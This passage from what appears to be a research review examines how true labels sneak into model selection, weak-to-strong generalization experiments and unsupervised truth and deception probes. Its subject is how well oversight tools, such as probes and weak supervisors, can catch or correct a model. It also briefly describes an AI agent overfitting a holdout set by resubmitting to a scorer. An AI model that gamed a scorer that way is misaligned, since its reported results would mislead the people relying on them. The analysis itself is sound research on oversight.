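An oracle with unlimited target labels ranks configurations by the target score itself, so r = 1 and its expected score is μ + σm_k. The expected oracle gap is (1 − r)σm_k, where r is the value for selection by validation score. The gap is large when target scores differ a lot between configurations and validation scores predict them poorly.

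The formula doesn't include the average drop in accuracy between the domains. A shift can lower every model's score without affecting selection, as long as the models' ranking stays the same. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10, but models that had done better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, so the old scores would still have been a good basis for choosing a model.

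Suppose methods A and B each have 20 configurations. A's target scores have a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 4, while B's have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 1. A is worse on average, but its best configurations are much better than B's.

| Correlation between validation and target scores | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (oracle) | 75.5 | 71.9 |
| 0.5 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| 0.2 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
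| 0 | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| −0.5 | 64.3 | 69.1 |

With the oracle, A wins by 3.6 points, but with a correlation of 0.2, B wins by 0.9. The two methods tie at a correlation of about 0.36, so a paper that reports only the oracle comparison leaves out the number a team needs to choose between them.

When the correlation is negative, choosing the model with the best validation score is worse than choosing at random. Random choice would give 68 for A and 70 for B. Trying more configurations then makes the result even worse, because a longer search finds models that are better on the source and worse on the target. This happened with Colored MNIST's third domain, where the models that relied most on colour had the best source scores.

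Real oracles have limited labels, so both effects occur together. Suppose the oracle uses 500 labelled target examples to choose among the 20 configurations, with independent errors. The table shows the chosen model's average score, measured in different ways.

| What the researcher reports | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's choice, scored on the same 500 examples | 76.4 | 74.3 |
| Oracle's choice, scored on fresh target examples | 74.6 | 70.8 |
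| Choice made on source data (r = 0.2), scored on fresh target examples | 69.5 | 70.4 |

Using fresh examples removes the luck, which was worth 1.8 points to A and about 3.5 to B. B had gained more from luck because its configurations were so similar. Removing it increases A's lead from 2.1 to 3.8 points, although A would lose in deployment. A had gained more than B from the oracle's information about the target.

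The normal model is only an approximation. A search often includes a few runs that fail completely, for instance from too high a learning rate. These runs score badly on both domains and raise the overall correlation, even if validation scores are useless for choosing among the runs that worked. Hu and Tang found a similar problem when a few disastrous rewrites skewed their results and the normal formula overstated how reliable the measured differences were. Checkpoints from one run also resemble one another, so 20 checkpoints offer less choice than 20 separate runs.

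### Unequal numbers of trials

Researchers often tune their own method more thoroughly than the baseline. Suppose the target scores of two methods follow the same normal distribution, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2, but the researcher tries 100 configurations of one and five of the other. The expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws is 2.51, and of five draws 1.16. With the oracle, the first method's expected score is therefore 75.0 and the second's is 72.3, a lead of 2.7 points that comes entirely from the number of trials. The lead would hold on a fresh test set, since the longer search did find a better model.

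Under source validation with a correlation of 0.2, the same imbalance gives the method with more trials an advantage of only about half a point. With a correlation of −0.5, the method with fewer trials would win, 68.8 to 67.5. Extra trials therefore help a method much more under oracle selection.

Companies can have this kind of advantage on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a leading leaderboard for language models, let a few providers test several versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

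Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting results as a curve over the tuning budget. Take all the validation scores from a random search. For each observed score s, let F(s) be the share of scores at or below s, and G(s) the share strictly below it. The chance that the best of n trials scores exactly s is then F(s)ⁿ − G(s)ⁿ, which gives

expected best score after n trials = Σ s × (F(s)ⁿ − G(s)ⁿ).

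A researcher can plot expected score against the number of trials using runs that are already finished. Dodge and colleagues did this for two text classifiers, with 50 trials each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials, and a neural network did with more. In another comparison, the best of three word representations changed as the available computing time increased from under two hours to ten days.

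They add a rule for comparisons with unequal tuning budgets. If the method with the smaller budget wins, tuning it more wouldn't change the result, but if the method with the larger budget wins, the reason could be the method or the budget. Readers usually couldn't apply this rule, because only 10% of the 50 papers Dodge and colleagues sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference reported the number of tuning trials.

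Both the curve and the rule assume that validation data resembles the data the model will be used on. Under a distribution shift, the expected validation score still rises with every trial, but the target score of the selected model may rise slowly or fall. A method that wins with five trials could therefore lose with 100. Researchers who have target labels can check this by selecting a model with source validation at each trial budget and plotting its target score.

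### Reusing a holdout set

The examples so far assume that the list of configurations is fixed in advance. A researcher who looks at each score before deciding what to try next, or an AI agent that keeps resubmitting to a scorer, can overfit the holdout set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could beat 50% on new data. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both the training set and the holdout set, then combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63% on the holdout set.

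Thresholdout, a version of the reusable holdout, gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout data. When the analyst requests a model's accuracy, the algorithm computes it on both the training and holdout sets. If the two figures differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. Otherwise, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

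With n holdout examples, Thresholdout can answer exponentially many questions in n, as long as fewer than roughly n² of them reveal overfitting. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, found that answering many more than n² adaptive questions is computationally hard in general. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) lowered the number of questions at which this hardness begins to close to n². These are worst-case results. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions, where teams submit repeatedly against the same data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

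Thresholdout's guarantee requires a holdout set drawn at random from the distribution the analyst cares about. If the holdout data comes from the source domain, the algorithm keeps the estimate of source accuracy reliable, but source accuracy may be the wrong thing to maximize. If the data comes from the target domain, the researcher is still using an oracle, though its scores are more trustworthy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention adding this kind of noise as an alternative to their limit of 20 queries.

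Thresholdout would also work badly with source data as the training set and target data as the holdout. If a grader gets 94% of short programs right and 71% of long ones, its accuracy differs by 23 points because of the shift. That is far above the 4-point threshold in Dwork and colleagues' experiments, so nearly every question would use up some of the budget.

### Reading an oracle result

With enough target labels, an oracle picks the best configuration the researcher tried, so its score is an upper bound for any selection rule choosing among the same candidates. If a method fails even with oracle selection, the selection rule is not the cause. The method might still work with more trials or with settings outside the search range, but a reader has good reason to doubt it.

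A good score under oracle selection shows only that a good configuration exists. In the earlier example, better selection could raise method A by up to 6.0 points and method B by only 1.5, so research on selection rules would be more worthwhile for A. Comparing A's oracle score of 75.5 with B's source-validated score of 70.4 would wrongly suggest that A is 5.1 points better, when A scores 0.9 points lower than B if both are source-validated.

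The opposite comparison can be convincing. If a method tuned only on source data beats a baseline that was tuned with target labels and given at least as many trials, taking those labels away from the baseline probably would not help it catch up.

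## How much of weak-to-strong generalization depends on choosing checkpoints with true labels?

Burns and colleagues study weak supervision by using a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman model. Every task in their experiment has ground truth, so they could measure how much the larger model outperformed its supervisor, and how much better it would have done if they had used the ground truth to decide when to stop training.

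They first fine-tune the small model on ground truth, and its predictions on fresh examples become the weak labels. They then fine-tune the large model, the student, on those weak labels. For comparison, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on ground truth and call its accuracy the strong ceiling. *Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when the student does better than its supervisor. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures how much better:

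PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% right and the ceiling model 90%. If the student's last checkpoint gets 72%, its PGR is 12/30, or 0.40. If an earlier checkpoint of the same run gets 76.5%, its PGR is 16.5/30, or 0.55. Choosing the earlier checkpoint adds 4.5 points of accuracy but 15 points of PGR. The same accuracy gain would add even more PGR if the supervisor were closer to the ceiling.

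Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. On 22 language benchmarks, which they turned into yes-or-no questions, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. On chess puzzles, PGR ranged from near zero to above 40%, depending on the supervisor. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two ChatGPT responses a person preferred, PGR was usually about 10%.

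### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

Overfitting to individual examples usually takes several passes through the data, but a student can pick up a weak supervisor's errors on the first pass because they reflect general habits. If the supervisor tends to accept long answers, every new example reinforces that tendency in the student. With unlimited data, the student would copy its supervisor perfectly, and its PGR would be zero. In practice, the student often learns the real task first and the supervisor's errors later. On reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch.

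A validation set of weak labels can't fully reveal this, because it contains the same errors. Let w be the share of examples that the supervisor gets right, p the student's accuracy on those examples, and q its accuracy on the ones the supervisor gets wrong. With two possible answers,

true accuracy = wp + (1 − w)q

agreement with the weak labels = wp + (1 − w)(1 − q).

Learning to correct the supervisor raises q, which increases true accuracy and reduces agreement with the weak labels. In the example above, w is 0.60. If the earlier checkpoint has p = 0.90 and q = 0.5625, its true accuracy is 76.5% and its agreement is 71.5%. If the last checkpoint has p = 0.95 and q = 0.375, its true accuracy is 72% and its agreement is 82%. A team that validates on weak labels would keep the last checkpoint, even though it is less accurate. The team can still use weak labels to detect a student that has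 barely learned the task or has memorized quirks of its training examples.

The size of the problem depends on how easily the student can learn the errors in the weak labels. Burns and colleagues made several sets of weak labels with equal accuracy but different kinds of errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster than they learned a small model's natural errors. In an extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every prompt, so that the student only had to copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

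In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for superhuman models, which will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. The choice of checkpoint could then matter more than it did in their experiments.

### What true labels added

Burns and colleagues tested "cheating" early stopping, which keeps whichever checkpoint of a run has the highest accuracy on the true test labels. They state that this oracle selection is not a valid method. On the language tasks, it gave a PGR 15 points higher than using the last checkpoint and 10 points higher than stopping on weak labels. Stopping on weak labels therefore captured only about a third of the possible improvement over the last checkpoint.

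On reward modelling, choosing the checkpoint with true labels added about 5 points over using the last checkpoint. This is a large relative improvement, since plain fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap. All of these figures are probably a little too high because of the winner's curse, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote on reward modelling.

Burns and colleagues didn't use true labels to choose checkpoints for their main results, including their finding that GPT-4 typically recovers about half the performance gap on language tasks under a GPT-2-level supervisor. On the language tasks, they stopped training according to weak labels on a held-out validation set. On chess and reward modelling, they used no early stopping. They did use true labels to stop training when they reported recovering 30–40% of the gap on reward modelling. That result also used *generative fine-tuning*,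 which first trains the student to predict the text of the conversations without any preference labels. They offer it as an illustration of what ideal stopping could achieve.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

Another way to stop a student from copying errors is to reward it for trusting its own judgement. Burns and colleagues did this with an auxiliary confidence loss:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x)).

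Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to question x is yes, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, which measures how badly a prediction fits its target. f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how strongly the student is trained toward its own rounded predictions.

Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.3, the student gives 0.8, and t is 0.5. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its own answer. Burns and colleagues raise α gradually from zero over the first 20% of training, so the supervisor has most of the influence at the start.

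With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the loss also made the choice of checkpoint less important. Stopping on true labels instead of weak ones added 15 points of PGR under plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

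Even if only plain fine-tuning used true labels to decide when to stop, it would therefore score roughly 40%, and the confidence loss would score roughly 80%. These figures are approximate because they come from adding medians, but the error is unlikely to be anywhere near 40 points.

True labels could also have influenced the choice of loss settings. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 language datasets. They don't say which labels they used for tuning, but the footnote on their repeated checks against ground truth suggests that they used true ones. On the other 14 datasets, they applied settings tuned elsewhere, as a team would have to do for tasks it can't check. The largest gain came with GPT-4, which they had held out from tuning, so repeated tuning on its test scores can't explain that gain.

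Two details weaken this evidence. The maximum α was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, and Burns and colleagues don't explain how they chose the higher value without tuning on GPT-4. They also set t so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". This suited their datasets, which they had balanced, but an overseer may not know the true proportion. Burns and colleagues suggest estimating it from the supervisor's predictions. The balancing made little difference for most datasets and model pairs, though it helped significantly in a few.

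Choosing the method relied on ground truth more than choosing α did. The confidence loss worked best on the language tasks. On chess, bootstrapping worked best, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises a still larger one. Bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, where generative fine-tuning worked best. Burns and colleagues also tried many other ideas, including dropout, weight averaging and rephrased inputs, and found no consistent benefit.

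They learned which method suited which task by scoring the results against ground truth. On the held-out datasets, the confidence loss carries over to other language benchmarks. But an overseer with an unfamiliar task would not know whether the task resembles a language benchmark or a chess puzzle.

### Replications on open models

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. It used the supervisor's predictions on a validation set to decide when to stop training. It used ground-truth labels to train the supervisor and the ceiling model and to score the test set. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. This is good evidence that weak-to-strong generalization can occur without using true labels to decide when to stop training.

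The evidence for the confidence loss was weaker. The loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, which would happen about 1% of the time if the two were equally good and the datasets independent. But tests that also use the size of each difference gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which suggests that the loss hurt more on the datasets where it did worse than it helped on the others. EleutherAI points out that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect between models of about these sizes, so the two sets of results are compatible.

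EleutherAI also tried relabelling the data with the trained student, two other loss functions, and probes that drop or replace suspicious labels. None gave a consistent improvement. Varying the probes' settings and layers didn't produce an obviously better combination. EleutherAI concludes that developers would still need a "validation set" with labels more reliable than ordinary human supervision, because they have to check even a model that happens to generalize well.

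Lang, Huang and Li (2026) also tested the confidence loss in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as a baseline for their own method. They trained Qwen-14B with the default settings in OpenAI's published code. The table gives PGR in percent.

| Supervisor and task | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 46.0 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 3.9 | −10.8 | 14.9 |
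| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 21.4 | 27.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 17.6 | 32.9 | 40.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21.2 | 20.9 | 44.6 |

The confidence loss improved PGR by an average of 6 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it raised PGR by 15 points with one supervisor and lowered it by 15 with the other. Fixed settings can therefore work on average, but a team without true labels couldn't tell whether they were lowering performance in its own case.

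### Filters trained on other tasks

The selective method in the table trains a filter to predict whether the student can already answer a question correctly. The filter is trained on the true labels of ARC, a set of school science questions. If the filter puts the probability of a correct answer above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, the student trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

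Lang and colleagues used no true labels from the three target tasks to train the filter, and the method beat plain fine-tuning and the confidence loss in all six comparisons. It also beat plain fine-tuning on SciQ and BoolQ when they trained the filter on either of two other datasets. They kept the same threshold and loss weights throughout, so they didn't tune them for each task, but they don't report what data they used to choose them.

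The selective method also has ARC labels that the baselines lack. Lang and colleagues tested a version that trains on those labels but doesn't use the filter to choose between answers. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, this version achieved about three quarters of the selective method's gain over plain fine-tuning on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. Much of the benefit therefore came from training on additional true labels from another task.

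The filter also works less well on data that is less like its training data. Lang and colleagues scored filters by AUROC, the chance that a filter ranks a question the student can answer above one it can't, so 50% is no better than guessing. The ARC filter scored 89% on SciQ, which is also about science, but 48% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. A filter trained on GSM8K scored 69% there. Without GSM8K labels, a team couldn't directly check whether its filter still worked.

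In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a filter that uses the supervisor's internal activations to estimate whether each of the supervisor's answers is correct. The student then trained on the answers with the highest scores. For general-knowledge questions, they trained the filter on the MMLU benchmark and applied it to five other multiple-choice benchmarks without using their labels. In five of eight model pairings, students trained this way were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on ground truth. The filter-trained students were significantly better in one pairing and significantly worse in two.

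Their recovery measure starts from the student's accuracy before training rather than the supervisor's accuracy. This is a stricter test when the student is already much better than its supervisor. For example, Qwen3-14B scored 79.4% before training and 87.0% after training on ground truth, while its supervisor scored 52.6%. By the PGR formula, the untrained student would already have recovered 78% of the gap. Training on weak labels brought it to 86.0% without the filter and 87.1% with it, a difference of only about one point. The filter helped OLMo2-13B much more, raising its accuracy from 74.7% to 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for ground truth.

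The methods in this comparison share a training recipe and differ only in how they select examples, so the filter's advantage comes from selection. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the filter on one set of maths problems and used it on a harder set, where it recovered 89–93% of the gain from ground truth. The filter was less reliable when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. The accuracy they report for chess is for a filter trained on labelled chess puzzles, so it isn't evidence of transfer to a new domain.

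### Thresholds chosen on the test set

Some filters rely on how consistently the supervisor answers, so they don't need a labelled source task, but they still need a threshold for consistency. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, ask the supervisor each question several times in different forms and keep the half of the questions with the most consistent answers. They set this cut-off "empirically" and don't describe the data behind it, but they use the same one for all four datasets. The filter raised accuracy in 14 of 16 comparisons, so the gain doesn't depend on finding a new threshold for each dataset.

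Burns and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They kept only the 5–20% of weak labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, and no longer helped once accuracy reached 70–80%. An overseer who doesn't know the supervisor's accuracy would not know whether to filter so strictly.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a PGR of 120.5% on GSM8K with Llama 3 models, compared with 7.2% for plain fine-tuning. A PGR above 100% means the student beat the model trained on ground truth. The method samples ten answers to each question from the supervisor and keeps the questions on which enough of the answers agree. The student trains on these, then answers the discarded questions, and its most consistent answers go into a second round of training.

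The 120.5% is the best result over several thresholds, scored on the evaluation set. Shi and colleagues also published accuracies for the other first-round thresholds, so we can calculate how much lower the result would have been with a worse choice.

| First-round threshold | Accuracy after round one | PGR | Accuracy after round two | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.99 | 75% | 80.89 | 110% |
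| 60% | 80.07 | 95% | 81.50 | 121% |
| 70% | 80.28 | 99% | 81.19 | 115% |
| 80% | 80.06 | 95% | 80.74 | 107% |

Every threshold in the table beats plain fine-tuning, which got 75.20%, by a wide margin. The improvement on this task therefore doesn't depend on using true labels to choose the threshold, although the exact PGR of 120.5% does. The supervisor and the ceiling were about 5.6 points apart, so an accuracy difference of less than one point moves PGR by 14 points. With 1,319 test questions, sampling error is about one point. Shi and colleagues also varied the threshold for the second round, so the worst combination may score lower than the table shows.

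The best threshold can differ between tasks. In a further round with DeepSeek models, the strictest of three thresholds worked best on GSM8K and the loosest worked best on MATH, a harder set of problems. Shi and colleagues list automatic threshold selection as future work.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, weight each example instead of using a threshold. A small model scores two responses, and the example's weight grows from 0 to 1 as the difference between the scores increases. They got better results when they trained the small model on human labels for 30% of a preference dataset than when they used human labels for the whole dataset. But those labels come from the same dataset as the rest of the training examples, so the method still uses true labels from the target domain. They also ran each experiment only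 once and scored the results with another reward model instead of human judges.

### Could weak or unlabelled data replace true labels?

Theory gives some reason to expect a good stopping point to exist. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified neural network with plentiful data, a student can generalize beyond its supervisor if training stops early enough. The stopping time depends on the learning rate and properties of the data, so a developer can't use the theorem directly to decide when to stop. With limited data, the same analysis shows that early stopping isn't strictly necessary. More weakly labeled data wouldn't solve the problem by itself. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its statistical model, training on weak labels doesn't converge to the correct answer as data accumulates, because the labels are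 biased.

Developers could instead try to predict success from the models' internal representations. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes a metric for this, but the metric has its own hyperparameters. In one of three experiments, the researchers tuned them for each dataset over a grid of 98 combinations and reported the best result, which they could identify only by knowing how well the students had actually done. The other two experiments used fixed values, and in one of them the metric still correlated positively with performance under most of the other values tested.

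Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show what unlabelled data leaves out. For squared error, the difference between any two models a and b is

error(a) − error(b) = E[a²] − E[b²] − 2E[f · (a − b)],

where f is the correct answer and E is the average over target inputs. A team can calculate the first two terms from unlabelled inputs, but the last one requires the truth. Li and Cai use this equation to compare students trained on different mixtures of supervisors, and the same algebra applies to two checkpoints. If the team replaces f with a weak label g, model a looks better than it is by 2E[(g − f)(a − b)]. This quantity is positive when a has moved further than b towards the supervisor's errors, so weak-label validation favours exactly the checkpoints that have overfitted to the supervisor.

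Li and Cai also construct two cases with identical inputs, supervisors and students but different correct answers. In one, a student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. Nobody could tell the two cases apart using unlabelled data, however much they had. The proofs cover squared error and linear students with fixed settings, so they don't directly apply to fine-tuned language models.

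But the missing information can be small. When a team is choosing how to combine m supervisors, the number of true labels it needs depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, not on the size of the student's representation. For two checkpoints, the only unknown is the average of f · (a − b), which a team could estimate from trusted labels on a modest random sample of the target domain.

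## How are truth and deception probes tuned when the answers are unknown?

Researchers can try to read the answer from a model's activations instead of training the model on a weak supervisor's labels. A language model may represent whether a statement is true even when its output is false, and a probe might detect this. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains such a probe without labels. In this section, "Burns and colleagues" refers to the CCS team, not the team of the later weak-to-strong study, which Collin Burns also led.

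CCS takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out twice, once with each answer. The model processes both versions, and the researchers record its activations at the last word. They subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" version and the average "no" activation from every "no" version, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average over all questions of

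loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term lowers the loss for confident predictions. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS got 71.2% of answers right. The models' direct answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that made half of them "yes". A probe trained on true labels got 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues put absurd answers to other questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's direct answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

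### Seed, layer and sign

Training can end at different solutions depending on the random starting weights, so Burns and colleagues run it ten times and keep the probe with the lowest loss. This needs no labels. They similarly use the loss to choose between the encoder and decoder in models that have both.

But a low loss doesn't guarantee that the probe has found truth, because any feature that reliably differs between the two versions of a question can satisfy both terms of the loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, the final word, but the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either.

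The loss is less useful for choosing a layer. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, for simplicity, and found that middle layers sometimes worked better. With the absurd answers in the prompt, probes on UnifiedQA's encoder activations stayed accurate, while accuracy on its decoder activations dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%, so a team that had picked the decoder would have lost most of the protection it wanted from a probe.

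Researchers who have labels often use them to pick the layer. *LUMOS* (2026) trains a probe on every layer and selects one by AUROC on a labelled development set. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports results from the most accurate layer of each model and also plots the other layers. Both studies examine what information a model contains, so using labels is reasonable. A team that wants to use a probe on questions whose answers are unknown can't choose its layer this way.

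CCS also does not determine which end of the direction means "true". If a probe gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reversed probe gives 0.1 and 0.9 with the same loss. Burns and colleagues scored both versions on the test set and reported the higher accuracy, so a direction that gets 30% of answers right would be reported as 70% accurate.

A probe's sign is a single binary choice, but it can make a useless method look good. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, cite earlier work in which some probes with random weights reached high AUROC only because the researchers had picked the better sign. Mallen and colleagues therefore compare trained probes with random probes whose signs are picked the same way.

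A few trusted labels are enough to set the sign of a good probe. If one sign gives 70% accuracy and the other 30%, choosing the sign that gets more of 25 random labelled target questions right will succeed about 98% of the time. The team could also use labelled questions from an easier domain, as Mallen and colleagues do in nearly all of their experiments, but this works only if the probe's direction has the same meaning on the harder questions.

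Burns and colleagues describe how to set the sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts two statements, A and B, in opposite groups. If it has separated true from false, exactly one of them is true, so the combined statement "A and B" is false. The group where the probe puts such combinations is therefore the false one. They say this is possible in principle if the model can evaluate combined statements, but they used the test labels to set the sign in their own evaluations.

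### Stress tests of unsupervised probes

The original CCS tests used datasets with equal numbers of each answer, and every question had an answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without these advantages, and others with a distracting feature that a model might represent more strongly than truth. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The table shows the main methods and the choices that required true labels from the difficult tasks.

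| Method | What it learns from | Choices made with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Nothing beyond the prompt | No layer or sign to choose |
| Bootstrapped prompting | The model's own earlier answers, used as examples | No layer or sign to choose |
| CCS | Unlabelled difficult questions | Layer and sign |
| Principal component (PCA) probe | The direction along which "yes" and "no" versions differ most | Layer and sign |
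| Easy-to-hard probe | Labelled statements about which number is larger | Layer |
| CCS plus easy labels | Both kinds of data | Layer |

They also combined up to 256 random or PCA probes into ensembles. One version weighted each probe by whether it agreed with the rest, and another by its AUROC on the easy statements.

To test the distracting features, the researchers showed the model two solutions to a school mathematics problem from GSM8K, one right and one wrong. In one version, they picked a solution at random and added to the prompt that a professor favoured it. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion is probably more prominent in the model's activations than the other two features.

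A dataset of political statements, each labeled for both accuracy and political leaning, gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, the predictions of every method except the PCA ensembles matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. On news-site comments, most methods tended to detect toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual content.

The second set of tests varied the share of correct answers in the training data. CCS and PCA probes did much worse than with a balanced set when every GSM8K solution was correct, but about as well or better when every solution was wrong. This difference is surprising because in both cases truth depends entirely on whether the text ends in "yes" or "no", so subtracting the averages should remove the truth signal. A team that didn't know its proportion of correct answers could not have predicted which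 imbalance was harmful.

Imbalance also made it harder to detect malicious computer commands. Each example was a sequence of ten commands, either safe or part of an attempt to download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. This probe avoids the imbalance because it trains only on the statements about numbers. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the smaller model, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

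These figures may be too optimistic. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could get some of its score by detecting which model wrote the commands.

The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to right and wrong solutions and middling scores to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

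relative confidence = ½ × Var(mathematics scores) / Var(all scores),

where the two kinds of example have equal weight. It approaches 100% when the political scores cluster around the average mathematics score, and equals 50% when the two sets of scores have the same distribution. No method without labels for the difficult tasks reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. A user who trusted confident scores would therefore trust many scores on questions with no answer.

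### What the label-based choices mean for these results

Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on unmodified GSM8K, and for the fully unsupervised probes they chose whichever sign gave the higher AUROC. A team without labels could not have made either choice this way.

Choosing the sign this way can only raise a probe's score. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would drop to 0.30 if the team guessed the sign wrong, so CCS and PCA would do worse in practice than these experiments suggest. A wrong sign also can't explain their failures, because when a probe follows the professor's randomly assigned opinion, its predictions are unrelated to the correct answer and reversing them doesn't help.

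The researchers chose the layer, however, on clean data and for only one of the methods. True oracle selection would have meant trying every layer for each method on each modified dataset, which might have revealed one where truth was more prominent than the professor's opinion. The results are therefore not an upper bound on what these probes can do. But a team would still need some way to find any better layer without labels. A poor choice of layer also can't explain the whole pattern, because the prompting methods don't use a layer and still performed poorly with the distracting features.

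The comparison between probes favours CCS, which used the layer where it performed best on GSM8K and the better of two signs. The easy-to-hard probe had to use the same layer and get its sign from statements about numbers. The easy-to-hard probe's lead on malicious commands with the larger model is therefore more convincing than a lead for CCS would have been.

Ensembles were more robust to some distracting features, but no combination of the proposed remedies did well on all three challenges. The normalization from *Cluster-norm*, which subtracts averages within clusters of similar examples, made no appreciable difference in the tests with the professor's opinion.

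### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, avoid choosing a layer by working with the model's predictions. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. It scores a labelled dataset D by

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

To compute P(D), ICM has the model predict each label from all the other labelled examples, then adds up the log probabilities. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled correct. Without I(D), the search could get a high score by giving every example the same label. The hyperparameter α sets the balance between the two terms.

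The search starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model considers most likely, and fixes any contradictions. If U rises, it keeps the change. If U falls, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in U. The temperature T drops from 10 towards 0.01 during the search, so the search becomes less likely to keep changes that lower U. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels the search found.

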